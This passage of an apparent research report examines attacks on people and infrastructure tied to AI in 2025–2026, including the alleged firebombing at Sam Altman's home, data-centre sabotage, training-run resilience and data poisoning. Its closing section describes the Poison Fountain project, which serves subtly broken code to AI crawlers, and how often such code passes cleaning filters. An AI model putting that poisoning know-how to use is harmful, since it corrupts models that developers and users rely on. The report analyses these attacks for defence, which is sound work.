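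The law usually applies to installations that serve at least 500,000 people, though the federal states had asked for a much lower threshold. The Lichterfelde attack cut off power to about 100,000 people. Berlin's grid operator is large enough to be covered, but even an operator with a good plan may leave particular cables exposed, and laying a second route for each one would be slow and expensive. OSW also noted that the states run civil protection in very different ways. It reported calls for more money and equipment and for regular drills, which would help residents in any long blackout, whatever its cause.

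German politicians also want to publish less about where the grid runs. Giffey argued that security should take priority over transparency. Secrecy might make it harder for attackers to choose where to strike. But builders need to know where cables lie to avoid digging through them, and residents need some of the same information to judge new projects. Secrecy would also do little to protect equipment visible from the street. If the attackers were telling the truth about the undocumented cables, withholding maps would not have stopped them.

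## The 2026 attacks on an AI executive and a city councillor

In April 2026 attackers targeted the homes of two people connected with AI, rather than AI infrastructure. On 6 April someone shot at the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre. Four days later, prosecutors allege, Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and then threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Neither attack hurt anyone. A note at Gibson's house was about data centres. The writings that prosecutors attribute to Moreno-Gama were about human extinction, so his case has become part of an argument over whether people who warn of extinction encourage violence.

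### What prosecutors say happened on 10 April

The fullest account is the affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), which an FBI agent wrote to support the request for an arrest warrant. Such an affidavit needs to show only that there is good reason to arrest someone, and Villalobos warns that this one leaves out much of what investigators knew. It calls Altman "Victim-1" and OpenAI "Company-1", but state prosecutors have named both.

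According to the affidavit, at about 3.37 a.m. Moreno-Gama threw a lit petrol bomb at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate, and he ran away. SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026) reports that security staff put out the fire.

At about 5 a.m. he reached OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, and struck the glass doors with a chair. Security staff reported that he said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document. Cameras had filmed him at both places. El Nuevo Día's *Hombre acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI* (2026) says he arrived at the headquarters less than an hour after the first attack, but the times in the affidavit are nearly an hour and a half apart.

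According to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*, state prosecutors said at a bail hearing in May that Moreno-Gama had spent weeks preparing to rent a car, get a gun and ammunition, drive from Texas and buy kerosene. They claimed he wanted to kill the people in the house, or to force them out with fire and kill them as they left. The federal affidavit does not list a gun among the things police found on him. SFist reports that he flew to San Francisco, which is hard to reconcile with the prosecutors' account of a planned drive from Texas.

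Police have also looked for a possible accomplice. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a young woman phoned a San Francisco hotel on 8 April to ask for a late checkout for Moreno-Gama. In June police were still trying to identify her. The caller knew where he was staying, but she could have been a friend who knew nothing of his plans. Unless investigators find more, he is best described as an alleged lone actor.

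Altman suggested that a critical profile of him in *The New Yorker*, published earlier that week, might have contributed to the attack. But Moreno-Gama had checked into the hotel by 6 April, and prosecutors say he had been planning for weeks. If they are right, the article came too late to give him the idea, though it could still have strengthened his resolve. The timing also makes it unlikely that he was copying the Indianapolis shooting, which took place in the early hours of 6 April.

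### The document he carried

The affidavit divides the document into three parts. The first, "Your Last Warning", bore Moreno-Gama's name. Its author wrote that he had "killed /attempted to kill" Altman, which suggests he wrote it before he knew the result. This part also listed names and addresses that appeared to belong to chief executives and board members of AI companies and to investors.

In this part, the author wrote that if he was going to "advocate for others to kill and commit crimes", he had to "lead by example" and show that he was sincere. This is almost a textbook case of propaganda of the deed, though nothing in the affidavit shows that he had read the anarchists who invented the idea.

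The second part, "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction", discussed the danger AI poses to humanity. The third was a letter to Altman in case he survived, which called his survival a possible "sign from the divine" that he should redeem himself. On the day of the attack, Moreno-Gama apparently emailed a similar version of the document to people at his former college in Texas.

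Abrams treats the case as part of a surge in anti-technology extremism. The passages in the affidavit do not support that label. They attack AI and the people who build it, but they do not call for the destruction of all modern technology, as Kaczynski did. The unpublished parts of the document might do so. On the evidence so far, Moreno-Gama's alleged aim was much narrower, and many people share his fear of AI without opposing other technology.

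### The charges

Moreno-Gama faces separate federal and state cases. The federal complaint charges him with attempting to damage or destroy property with fire or explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten years. Federal law defines "firearm" to include incendiary devices, and the affidavit uses the term for the petrol bomb. SFist describes the second count as possession of an unregistered gun, which could mislead readers.

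The first federal count may depend more on the headquarters than on the house. The law protects property used in interstate commerce, and the US Supreme Court held in *Jones v. United States* (2000) that this does not include a private home its owner uses only as a residence. The affidavit specifically states that OpenAI operates in interstate commerce.

The state case, which is about the alleged intent to kill, consists of eight charges, including two counts of attempted murder, as well as attempted arson and possession of an incendiary device. According to 1News (2026), the second attempted murder charge concerns a security guard at Altman's home, and the possible penalties range from 19 years to life. By early May the authorities had still not said whether Altman was home at the time.

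Neither case includes a charge of terrorism. In *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, said it would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that the defendant meant to change public policy or coerce officials. American law defines domestic terrorism but has no general offence of that name, so the label would mainly affect the investigation and any sentence. The published passages of the document are directed at companies and their backers, not at the government, so prosecutors would probably need other evidence that he wanted to influence policy.

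### The defence and the state of the case

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. His lawyer, Diamond Ward, blamed a mental health crisis "and not any desire to harm", and accused prosecutors of overcharging him to please Altman. An assistant district attorney called the suggestion of special treatment "offensive and untrue".

Ward described him as an ordinary 20-year-old who attended community college, worked at a pizzeria and had no criminal record. She said he had started seeing a psychiatrist in February, two months before the attack, and had received more than one diagnosis. His parents also said he had recently become ill and that they had been trying to get him treatment. Prosecutors complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report, and Ward replied that she did not have to hand over the rest until closer to the trial.

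Judge Kenneth Wine refused bail. He accepted that Moreno-Gama might be seriously mentally ill, but thought the attack and the long preparation made him a danger to the public. The preparation makes it harder to argue that he acted on impulse, but it does not rule out psychosis, because a person can pursue a delusional aim methodically.

The court heard on 8 July that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). In California, diversion lets a judge suspend a prosecution while the defendant receives treatment, and it can end with the charges dropped. Ward said that the defence was not seeking diversion at that stage and that he had been in acute psychosis at the time of the attack. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which prosecutors would have to show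 they had enough evidence for a trial. As of the July hearing, no court had decided whether the allegations were true.

### The gunfire two days later

On 12 April a 25-year-old and a 23-year-old allegedly fired at Altman's house from a car and drove off. Police later caught them. Quiroz-Gutierrez calls this the second attack on the home in three days but adds that it was unclear whether the pair had targeted Altman.

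None of the details that Quiroz-Gutierrez gives about the shooting suggests a motive related to AI. Someone who disliked Altman might have copied the firebombing after news of it drew attention to the house, but people also fire guns from cars for reasons unrelated to who lives in a house. Like the explosion at the Mesa substation, the shooting should be left out of any count of attacks by opponents of AI until investigators establish a motive.

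### The shooting in Indianapolis

Someone fired 13 shots at Ron Gibson's home a few days after he spoke in favour of a data centre at a local meeting. Gibson and his son were unhurt. The attacker left a note reading "No Data Centers" in a plastic bag on the doorstep, according to Semafor's *Data-center proponents targeted by shooter* (2026).

The police called the shooting isolated, probably meaning that they saw no link to other attacks. This does not imply that the motive was private. Neither Semafor's April report nor Abrams's June article mentions an arrest. Abrams writes that a man fired the shots but does not identify him.

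The note is the only published evidence of the motive. The attacker probably meant it, since the note matched a decision that Gibson had just publicly supported, and the attacker took the extra risk of walking up to the door to leave it. However, an attacker with a private grudge could have left it to mislead the police, because many people in Indianapolis knew about the dispute over the data centre.

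The attack was more like the Swing riots than like anything Kaczynski did. Like the "Captain Swing" letters, the note was a demand that a particular person nearby stop doing a particular thing, and the shots reinforced it. The note contained no theory of technology, and there is no sign that its author cared what AI companies did elsewhere.

Gibson's opponents had ways to stop the project without endangering anyone. In the same week, a town of 12,000 people near St Louis, whose council had approved a data centre, voted out every council member who was up for re-election.

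### Threats to other officials

*Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) reports that by September local officials elsewhere were receiving threats over data centres and police had arrested residents at public meetings. Counting threats and arrests together would exaggerate the danger, because police may arrest someone at a meeting just for refusing to stop speaking or leave.

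Threats alone are also hard to count. American law protects much angry and insulting speech. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that a speaker at least recklessly ignored the risk that others would take the words as a threat of violence. "We will remember this in November" is ordinary politics, while a message giving an official's address and the times his children leave for school may well be a crime. Officials draw this line differently. Some report every abusive email, and others never go to the police.

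In June 2026 the FBI said it had disrupted a larger plot, to attack a martial arts event at the White House with explosive drones. The plot had too little to do with AI to count as an attack on it, although Abrams presents it as part of the trend towards anti-technology violence. She notes that, according to one affidavit, a suspect had recently been in contact with an "ultra-religious and anti-government" group, and that one of the group's many complaints was that data centres were using up communities' water. The complaint was the group's, and the target had no connection with data centres.

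### Campaigners who share the fear of extinction

Most people who campaign against AI because they think it could cause human extinction use lawful or peaceful methods. PauseAI, which started in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international agreement to pause the training of the most powerful models. It organises permitted protests and lobbies politicians. Stop AI, a smaller group from the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban and practises civil disobedience. Its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices and waited for the police to arrest them.

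Both groups have publicly committed to non-violence. Organisers can use that commitment to set rules for protests and to justify expelling someone, but it cannot bind people who leave because they have lost patience with peaceful methods, or people who have only read the group's arguments online.

The federal complaint against Moreno-Gama does not mention any campaign group. This is weak evidence about his contacts, because the affidavit covers only what the FBI needed for an arrest. Ward says Moreno-Gama had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger of AI. If this is true, he agreed with the lawful campaigners about both the danger and how to oppose it before he allegedly abandoned peaceful methods.

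### Whether warnings of extinction encourage violence

Abrams argues that apocalyptic language about AI can make violence seem urgent. People hear that the technology may kill everyone, sometimes from the AI companies themselves. Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong". People also see that the government has put few safeguards in place and that the democratic process is slow. Some may conclude that nobody else will act in time, and so attack to draw attention to the danger, disrupt the industry or harm the people who run it.

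Abrams's argument can be taken further. Most moral codes allow some violence in self-defence or to protect others. If a man believes that a company's executives are about to kill everyone, including his family, attacking one of them may look to him like defence. Few other political beliefs imply that so many lives are at stake. The extinction warning could therefore remove a moral objection that would normally keep a person from violence.

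People who give these warnings can answer that a sincere warning is not a call to attack. Someone who believes that AI may cause extinction would conclude that he should kill an executive only if he also believed that the killing would reduce the danger, that peaceful methods had failed and that he had the right to decide this alone. The warning includes none of these beliefs, and most campaigners reject all of them. They want governments to restrain every developer at once, which no private attack can do.

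They can add that the warning might be true. Nobody would expect a doctor to keep quiet about an epidemic because a frightened patient might assault a health official. Many people who have warned about AI are leading AI researchers. Altman himself signed a public statement in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so a rule that held speakers responsible for every listener's violence would have to apply to him too.

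American law is close to this second view. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish someone for advocating violence only if the words are meant to produce lawless action almost immediately and are likely to do so. A general warning about extinction comes nowhere near meeting that test, though lawful speech can still be careless.

The hardest case for the campaigners is an essay that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for *Time* magazine in 2023. He proposed an international ban on large training runs and said governments should be willing to destroy a data centre that broke it, by airstrike if necessary. Critics took this as encouragement to violence. Yudkowsky was describing how states might enforce a treaty, and he has said that he opposes attacks by individuals. State enforcement is different from individual violence, since all laws ultimately rest on the state's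 use of force. But a reader in a crisis could still remember the airstrike and forget that it was meant to enforce a treaty.

Moreno-Gama's alleged writings give each side some support. The fear of extinction was central to them. It fills a whole part of the document, and he had reportedly predicted in his Substack newsletter that AI would wipe out humanity. Without that belief, he would have had no obvious reason to travel to Altman's house, so the warnings probably influenced his choice of target.

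They explain much less about why he allegedly turned to violence. The call to kill executives is separate from the discussion of extinction in the document, and the author presented it as his own decision to set an example. According to Ward, he had held the same fear while supporting peaceful measures, and what changed in the months before the attack was his mental health. The letter's talk of a divine sign fits her account. The economist Aleksandar Tomic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the attacker was most likely a disturbed individual, but also a symptom of wider anxiety about technology that moves faster than institutions.

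A trial might show what he read and when he began to consider violence. Until then, the evidence is consistent either with an illness that made him fixate on the most frightening idea he knew or with beliefs that would have led him to violence even if he had been well. The Indianapolis shooting at least shows that opponents of AI can turn to violence without fearing human extinction.

Altman called for a calmer debate after the firebombing. He published a photograph of his husband and young son, hoping to evoke empathy, and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". He also wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified. A company facing heavy criticism has an interest in milder language, which is a reason to look closely at what people are being asked to stop saying. Campaigners can describe the full danger without portraying named executives as murderers, and they can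 say clearly that they oppose violence. They would give up very little by doing so, and it might influence the rare listener who is close to violence.

### Protecting executives and councillors

Altman's security worked reasonably well on 10 April. Guards put out the fire before it spread, cameras recorded the attacker's face and clothes, and staff at the headquarters kept him occupied until the police came. The prosecutor still told the judge it was "frankly luck" that nobody died. Guards and cameras at a house can limit the harm from an attack, but they cannot stop someone throwing a bottle over a fence.

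Homes have been a weak point for targets of campaigns against technology since Luddites shot William Horsfall on his way home in 1812. Companies can control who enters an office, but a house stands on a public street, and families live there. Large American companies have long paid to guard their chief executives' homes, and many spent more after a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in New York in December 2024. Semafor lists security among the new costs that hostility to technology imposes on companies.

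The list of names in Moreno-Gama's document included board members and investors, which suggests that protecting one famous executive is not enough. The public affidavit describes the list without reproducing it. Board members and investors may have no guards and may not think of themselves as public figures. Companies can help less prominent people by warning them when their names turn up and by asking websites that sell personal data to remove their addresses.

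Councillors are harder to protect than executives. Many work part time for modest pay, and few towns could afford to guard their houses. Their addresses are often in public records because they must live in the area they represent. After a gunman killed the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband at home in June 2025, several state legislatures took members' addresses off their websites. Town councils can do the same, although this does little against a neighbour who already knows where the councillor lives. Councils can also ask the police to patrol near a member's home around the time of a contentious vote.

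Councils can also post an officer at meetings or search people's bags at the door. Moving a hearing online would protect members better, but residents would lose one of their most direct lawful ways to object to a data centre.

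## Attacks on data centres and laboratories, and the loss of a data centre

Since November 2025, attackers have set fires at technology building sites in France and Italy, thrown corrosive paint into another site in Amsterdam, and smashed windows at an AI research institute in Montréal. None of these attacks is known to have delayed an AI model, and no opponent of AI is known to have destroyed a working data centre. The best evidence on the effects of such a loss comes from accidents and wars, including a battery fire in South Korea in 2025 and drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in 2026.

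### Fires at building sites in France and Italy

In November 2025 an insurrectionary anarchist cell set fire to a construction site in Meudon, near Paris, where Equinix, an American company that rents out space in data centres, was building what Lubrano calls an AI campus. Equinix designed the campus for the heavy power and cooling needs of AI training. In their statement, the attackers accused Equinix of complicity in mass surveillance and genocide, claiming that it worked with the companies behind AI weapons and surveillance systems used in Gaza and at borders.

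Equinix had already opened a data centre in Meudon in February 2025, and expected to invest €350 million in it by completion (Equinix, 2025). It also planned another building next door. The regional environmental authority published its opinion on that plan, MRAe Île-de-France's *Avis délibéré sur le projet de création d'un centre d'hébergement de données* (2025), in the same month as the fire. French developers normally need such an opinion before they get permission to build. The fire may therefore have hit unfinished parts of the first data centre or early work on the second. Lubrano gives no figure for the damage and mentions no delay.

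On 7 April 2026 attackers used incendiary devices at the site of a new technology centre for the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, a university in Pisa. The same day, others attacked electrical installations near Bourges, in central France, that supply arms factories. Anarchist cells claimed both attacks and denounced the ties between technology, research and war. This was also the complaint against the Army Mathematics Research Center in 1970. It covers far more than AI, so Pisa is a doubtful example of an attack on AI. Lubrano reports no damage figure or delay here either.

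Building sites are attractive to saboteurs because they are easier to enter than finished data centres and are usually empty at night. But an unfinished data centre holds no model weights or training data, and usually few chips. Burning one may delay its opening but does not interrupt AI work already under way elsewhere.

### The Microsoft site in Amsterdam

Activists have repeatedly targeted a data centre under construction near Amsterdam's Sloterdijk station. Pure Data Centres Group, a British company, is building three 85-metre towers there with a combined capacity of 78 megawatts. Dutch media name Microsoft as the only tenant. The developer avoided Amsterdam's restrictions on very large data centres by splitting the project into three buildings that each count as smaller, according to 24tv.ua's *Напад на центр обробки даних Microsoft*.

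One night in the summer of 2026, members of Extinction Rebellion, a climate movement that describes itself as non-violent, threw dozens of balloons over the fence of a Microsoft data centre construction site. They said the balloons held paint and corrosive chemicals, which they hoped would eat into the concrete foundation and rust its steel. The technology news site The Register doubted that the method would work, according to CNews' *Стройплощадку дата-центра Microsoft закидали «бомбочками» с кислотой, чтобы ускорить коррозию арматуры* (2026). Pure Data Centres said that the foundation was undamaged and that work continued on schedule. The company has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because the balloons could wet only the surface of the concrete.

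Extinction Rebellion objected to data centres' use of electricity and water, to job losses and to the use of artists' work without consent. It also cited allegations from a 2025 investigation that the Israeli military had stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The group accepted that some applications of AI are useful but thought most were undesirable. This position is far from anti-technology extremism, but the balloons were an attempt at sabotage, though they achieved little. The group told the newspaper NRC that it planned similar actions at other data centres.

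On Friday 6 November protesters used ladders to climb the fence of a Microsoft data centre site in Amsterdam and cut an opening for others. Some climbed a crane and hung a banner from it. About 100 people entered, according to Africanews' *Netherlands* (2026), while the organisers claimed several hundred. Police detained 150 to 200 people on suspicion of trespassing (Corder and Naishadham, *Protesters break into Microsoft data center site in Amsterdam*, 2026). Africanews' figure is therefore probably too low, unless police also detained people outside the fence.

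The climate and justice group Geef Tegengas ("Push Back") organised the protest, and Extinction Rebellion and pro-Palestinian activists joined it. Microsoft has acknowledged selling cloud services and software to the Israeli military (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Activists occupy site of Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam*). Nathan Timmer of Geef Tegengas said the data centre would be used only for "AI slop", warfare and surveillance, and promised more protests until construction stopped.

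Apart from the cut fence and the clashes with police, the occupation was closer to civil disobedience than to sabotage. The builders probably lost more working time to it than to the balloons, since they could hardly operate a crane with protesters on it, but one lost day matters little to a project that takes years.

Protesters also said the site could use as much electricity as all of Amsterdam's households, a claim that Africanews notes has no independent support. A rough calculation suggests the claim is too high but not absurd. Running at its full 78 megawatts all year, the site would use about 680 gigawatt-hours. Amsterdam's nearly half a million households would use almost 1,000 gigawatt-hours a year if each used 2,000 kilowatt-hours.

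Dutch politicians have restricted data centres far more effectively than saboteurs have. Data centres used 4.6 per cent of the country's electricity in 2024, and the national government has limited their size because they strain the grid, according to DutchNews.nl (2026). Amsterdam stopped accepting new data centres and extensions in 2025, though plans already submitted could still go ahead.

### Broken windows at Mila

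Shortly before midnight on 15 September 2026, about ten people smashed several windows at Mila and sprayed graffiti on its walls, according to the police account in Global News' *10 people suspected of vandalism at AI institute in Montreal*. Vandals also damaged a nearby building belonging to an AI company. Wilkins (2026) reports both attacks in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, but "ransack" is too strong for the broken glass and graffiti he describes. Police arrested a 25-year-old woman near the scene and later released her without conditions.

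The attackers' reasons are known only from what they painted, which included the slogan "burn the data centers". Luccioni and LaCroix reproduce a photograph of a Montréal building with the anarchist circled A and the words "social war on the smart city". If the same people painted it, they probably had some sympathy with insurrectionary anarchism. The Canadian Press' *Offices of Montreal-based artificial intelligence institute vandalized, one arrested* (2026) reported that a large AI conference Mila had helped organise was due to start within hours, and this timing suggests that the attackers also wanted attention.

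Mila was an odd place for that slogan because it is an academic institute and its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists warning that advanced AI could escape human control.

Vandals also left anti-AI slogans near Regina, in western Canada, where work had begun on a 300-megawatt data centre. The head of the local council told CJME, a radio station, that the project was "going ahead — whether some people like it or not".

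### The plot against an Amazon data centre

The most serious known American plot against a data centre was unrelated to AI. In 2021 Seth Aaron Pendley, a 28-year-old Texan, planned to blow up an Amazon data centre in northern Virginia. According to the Department of Justice, he told an informant that he hoped to "kill off about 70% of the internet". He believed that the FBI and the CIA used Amazon's servers there, and he wanted to provoke the government into a reaction that would turn Americans against it.

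The FBI learned of him after a member of the public reported his posts on a militia forum. An undercover agent supplied him with fake explosives, and police arrested him as soon as he collected them. He pleaded guilty and received a ten-year prison sentence.

Pendley's figure resembles a popular claim that 70 per cent of the world's internet traffic passes through Loudoun County, Virginia. Even if this were true, the traffic would be spread over many buildings. The internet is also made up of tens of thousands of separately run networks, which can usually send data along another route when one fails. Amazon divides its Virginia servers among several "availability zones", groups of data centres with separate power supplies. Destroying one building would have been a disaster for anyone inside and for customers with no copies of their data elsewhere, but most of the internet would have kept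 working.

A fault in shared software can cause more disruption than a bomb in one building. In October 2025 an error in Amazon's Virginia systems disrupted thousands of websites and apps for much of a day without damaging any buildings. Most of the internet continued to work.

### Three cases of real losses

The fire at South Korea's government data centre in Daejeon on 26 September 2025 was an accident. Workers were moving lithium-ion batteries out of a server room, partly to reduce the risk of fire, when a battery ignited. Firefighters took almost a day to put the fire out. The fire destroyed 96 government systems, and officials shut down hundreds more to protect them, leaving 709 offline in total. People could not use digital identity cards, postal banking or many other public services.

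The worst permanent loss was G-Drive, an online storage service where civil servants kept their working files. It held 858 terabytes, and the government had no copy outside the building. Officials recovered some documents from individual computers and other systems, but the rest were lost.

Some important services returned within days. Restoring roughly half of the systems took about three weeks, and the last ones stayed down until around the end of the year. South Korea had other government data centres, but most of the systems in Daejeon had no duplicate ready to take over. Running them elsewhere required installing new equipment and setting up the software again.

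Amazon's losses in the Gulf resulted from war. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a facility in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting. In the Emirates, the strikes seriously impaired two of its three availability zones. Amazon designs many of its services to survive the loss of one zone, but some failed when two were impaired at once.

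Amazon urged its customers to move their work to other parts of the world and warned that recovery would take a long time. Customers with recent backups in another country could restart there fairly quickly. Others had to wait or rebuild their systems, and no reliable public total exists for what they permanently lost.

In October 2026 a large fire broke out at Yandex's main data centre in Sasovo, Russia. According to *« Perturbation importante du réseau »* (Baba Aissa, 2026), the Russian technology company first reported power problems in its cloud service and later blamed a drone. The war in Ukraine makes a drone strike plausible, though Yandex made the claim within hours of the fire.

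No opponent of AI has used anything close to drones that can hit several buildings in one night. The Daejeon fire is a better guide to what a small group might achieve, because a fire in one critical room caused severe damage. It was so severe mainly because the government had kept too few copies of its systems and files.

### Why a training run is harder to move

A cloud service handles millions of small, mostly independent requests. If one site fails, software can send new requests to another that holds a copy of the data. The remaining sites may slow down, or the company may have to turn off less important features, but it doesn't need a single replacement building with the same capacity.

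Training is much harder to divide among sites. The chips work on different parts of the same calculation, and every few seconds they have to exchange results before they can go on. This requires extremely fast connections, which are easiest to provide within one building or campus. A developer that lost a site with 100,000 chips could not simply continue on 1,000 spare chips in each of 100 other places, because the chips would spend much of their time waiting for data.

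Some developers can spread a training run over several sites. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across several data centres. Losing one site might then slow the run rather than stop it, but the sites need fast links and software that works despite the distance between them.

Short interruptions to training are routine. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, most of them due to faulty hardware. Engineers excluded the faulty machine, loaded the last checkpoint and resumed training. A saboteur who caused one more interruption of this kind would hardly delay the training.

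### The cost of an interruption

If an hour on one chip is assumed to be worth $2, a training run on 100,000 chips uses $200,000 of computing every hour. If the developer saves a checkpoint every hour and a fault strikes at a random moment, the run loses half an hour of work on average, worth $100,000. The chips also sit idle while engineers restart the run. The table adds two hours for this idle time and compares the total with more serious losses.

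| What happens | Computing time lost | Value at $200,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| A fault midway between hourly checkpoints | 30 minutes | $100,000 |
| The same fault, plus two hours to restart | 2.5 hours | $500,000 |
| The site is lost, and another takes over after 14 days | 336 hours | About $67 million |
| The only checkpoints burn after 45 days of training | 1,080 hours | $216 million |
| The site is out of use for 180 days | 4,320 hours | $864 million |

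Hourly checkpoints are probably too infrequent for a run of this size. If faults were as common per chip as in Meta's run, a run on 100,000 chips would have one about every 30 minutes and would often fail before reaching the next checkpoint. But saving too often wastes time if the chips have to pause during each save. A standard rule of thumb for the best interval is √(2 × S × F), where S is the time a save takes and F is the average time between faults. With a 30-second save and a fault every 30 minutes, the best interval is about five and a half minutes. An interruption would then waste only about $9,000 of computing on average, not counting restart time.

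The $864 million for a lost site is the value of the computing that the developer could not do there, not the money it would lose. A developer that rents the site might be able to stop paying for it, and insurance might cover part of the loss. But the figure leaves out the cost of rebuilding. If a fire destroyed all the chips and each cost $30,000 to replace, replacing them alone would cost $3 billion.

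A 180-day loss can delay a model by much less than 180 days. If the developer had a recent checkpoint elsewhere and could free up a similar site in two weeks, the run would finish about two weeks late, though other projects would lose the use of the second site's chips. A developer with only one large site would have to wait for repairs, rent chips from competitors or train a smaller model. The effect on AI progress as a whole would depend on what other developers did in the meantime.

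### Copies and spare capacity

Keeping checkpoints off-site takes few resources compared with the work they protect. A checkpoint for a model with a trillion weights takes up roughly 14 terabytes, assuming 14 bytes per weight, including the extra numbers needed to resume training. A connection of 100 gigabits per second could send that to another city in about 20 minutes. Even G-Drive's 858 terabytes would have taken less than a day at that speed.

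The copy has to be far enough away to survive whatever destroys the original. When a fire destroyed an OVHcloud data centre in Strasbourg in 2021, some of the French company's customers found that their backups had been on the same site. The developer also needs to test that it can load the copy and restart the run, because a backup may be incomplete or depend on software that was lost with the data centre.

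More copies give thieves more chances to steal the model. A complete checkpoint includes the weights, so someone who obtained one could use the model or continue training it. Developers therefore encrypt the copies and limit who can open them. They must also keep the encryption keys in more than one place, or a fire at the main site could destroy the only keys and make the backup useless.

Spare computing capacity is much more expensive than spare storage. By the assumptions above, 100,000 idle chips would waste about $1.75 billion of computing a year, roughly twice the value of the computing lost in a 180-day outage. Keeping a full duplicate of a site idle would therefore make sense only if a developer expected to lose a site very often. Deciding in advance which experiments or customer services to take chips from in an emergency is much cheaper. Large developers with several sites can do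 this more easily than small ones.

### Securing the site

A finished data centre usually has fences, cameras, guards and several locked doors between the street and the servers. Operators also divide the building into fire-resistant sections so that a fire in one room does not destroy the rest. The Daejeon fire is a strong reason to keep batteries apart from servers, whether to limit accidental fires or arson.

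Construction sites are harder to protect because the fence moves as the work progresses and hundreds of people from different contractors come and go. Builders can at least keep fuel and other flammable materials away from the perimeter, patrol at night, and delay bringing in chips until the permanent doors and alarms are working. The November occupation in Amsterdam showed that a fence may not stop a crowd with ladders. But the occupiers announced themselves and waited for the police, so it would be a mistake to plan for them as if they were arsonists.

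Better protection at the main building can also push attackers towards easier targets. Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* argues that these include contractors, cooling equipment and power supplies, and warns that sabotage at one of them could interrupt a whole facility without the attacker coming near it. This is possible, but the data centres that kept running through Berlin's blackout suggest that backup power makes such an interruption harder to cause. Cooling should have similar redundancy, because chips overheat within minutes when it fails.

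Staff and contractors may also know which equipment is hardest to replace, so operators check their backgrounds and limit each person's access to the areas their job requires. Operators need to protect plans and access records too. *ShinyHunters affirme avoir volé les plans et secrets de sécurité d’un géant* (Claessens, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the hacking group ShinyHunters claimed to have stolen site plans and information about physical access from CyrusOne, a large data centre operator whose customers include Microsoft and Meta. Hackers have reason to exaggerate such claims. ShinyHunters is known for extortion, not for opposing AI, but stolen plans could reach people with other aims. An operator that suspects such a theft can change locks, passes and guard routines, but it cannot easily move its cables or cooling plant.

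Police, utilities, operators and contractors may each notice only part of the preparations for an attack. The Counter Extremism Project recommends that they share information and look for signs such as a specific target, reconnaissance and the means to attack, rather than opposition to AI alone. Police can usefully check a guard's report that a stranger photographed the same gate on several nights, but would mostly waste their time on a list of everyone who spoke against the building at a council meeting.

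## Sabotage of training data and sabotage by insiders

Saboteurs can damage an AI model without going near a data centre. In January 2026 the press reported on Poison Fountain, an anonymous project that asks website owners to feed corrupted text to the programs that collect training data. Its organisers oppose AI, but the project is not known to have damaged any model. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern who it said had interfered with its model training. The intern allegedly spoiled training work, apparently because he was unhappy with how his team shared out its resources.

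### Poison Fountain

Developers gather much of their training text with crawlers, programs that visit web pages and copy them. The Poison Fountain project generates text and computer code that look normal but contain deliberate errors, and website owners show this material to AI companies' crawlers. The organisers wrote that they wanted to damage machine intelligence, which they described as a threat to the human species. The website Futurism half-jokingly suggested the project to readers who find blowing up data centres too extreme.

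The organisers are anonymous. Futurism, following the technology site The Register, reported that they work for major American AI companies, and Red Hot Cyber says there are five of them. Both reports rely on what The Register was told, and nobody has publicly confirmed it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a service run by a single developer, who also wrote more than half of the posts in its Reddit forum. The developer may have helpers, but the operation looks small.

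Data poisoning is a small part of online opposition to AI. Zhang and colleagues searched 931,640 posts in 25 Reddit communities and found 3,312 that discussed or reported actions against AI, including mild ones such as checking essays for machine-written text. Of these, 151 (4.6 per cent) concerned data poisoning.

The researchers then collected 2,000 samples of Poison Fountain's output in August 2026. About two-thirds of the code samples contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic, and the rest may have been harmless. They ran the code through a public set of filters that developers use to clean training data, and 93.6 per cent of it passed, compared with 95.0 per cent of real code. These filters mainly check whether a file looks like proper code and barely check whether the code is correct.

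This result is less alarming than it looks, because the filters were built for files from public code repositories. Poison Fountain serves its code on web pages, so someone would have to upload the code to a repository before it reached such filters. The largest AI companies also keep their filters secret, and these may be stricter.

Some of the material has reached sources that developers take data from. Zhang and colleagues found 564 documents from three anti-AI web addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. Some came from "tarpits", which trap crawlers in endless mazes of generated pages to waste their time. One tarpit page was also in FineWeb, a published training dataset. The 564 documents are a tiny share of Common Crawl, which adds billions of pages a year, and their presence there does not mean that anyone trained a model on them.

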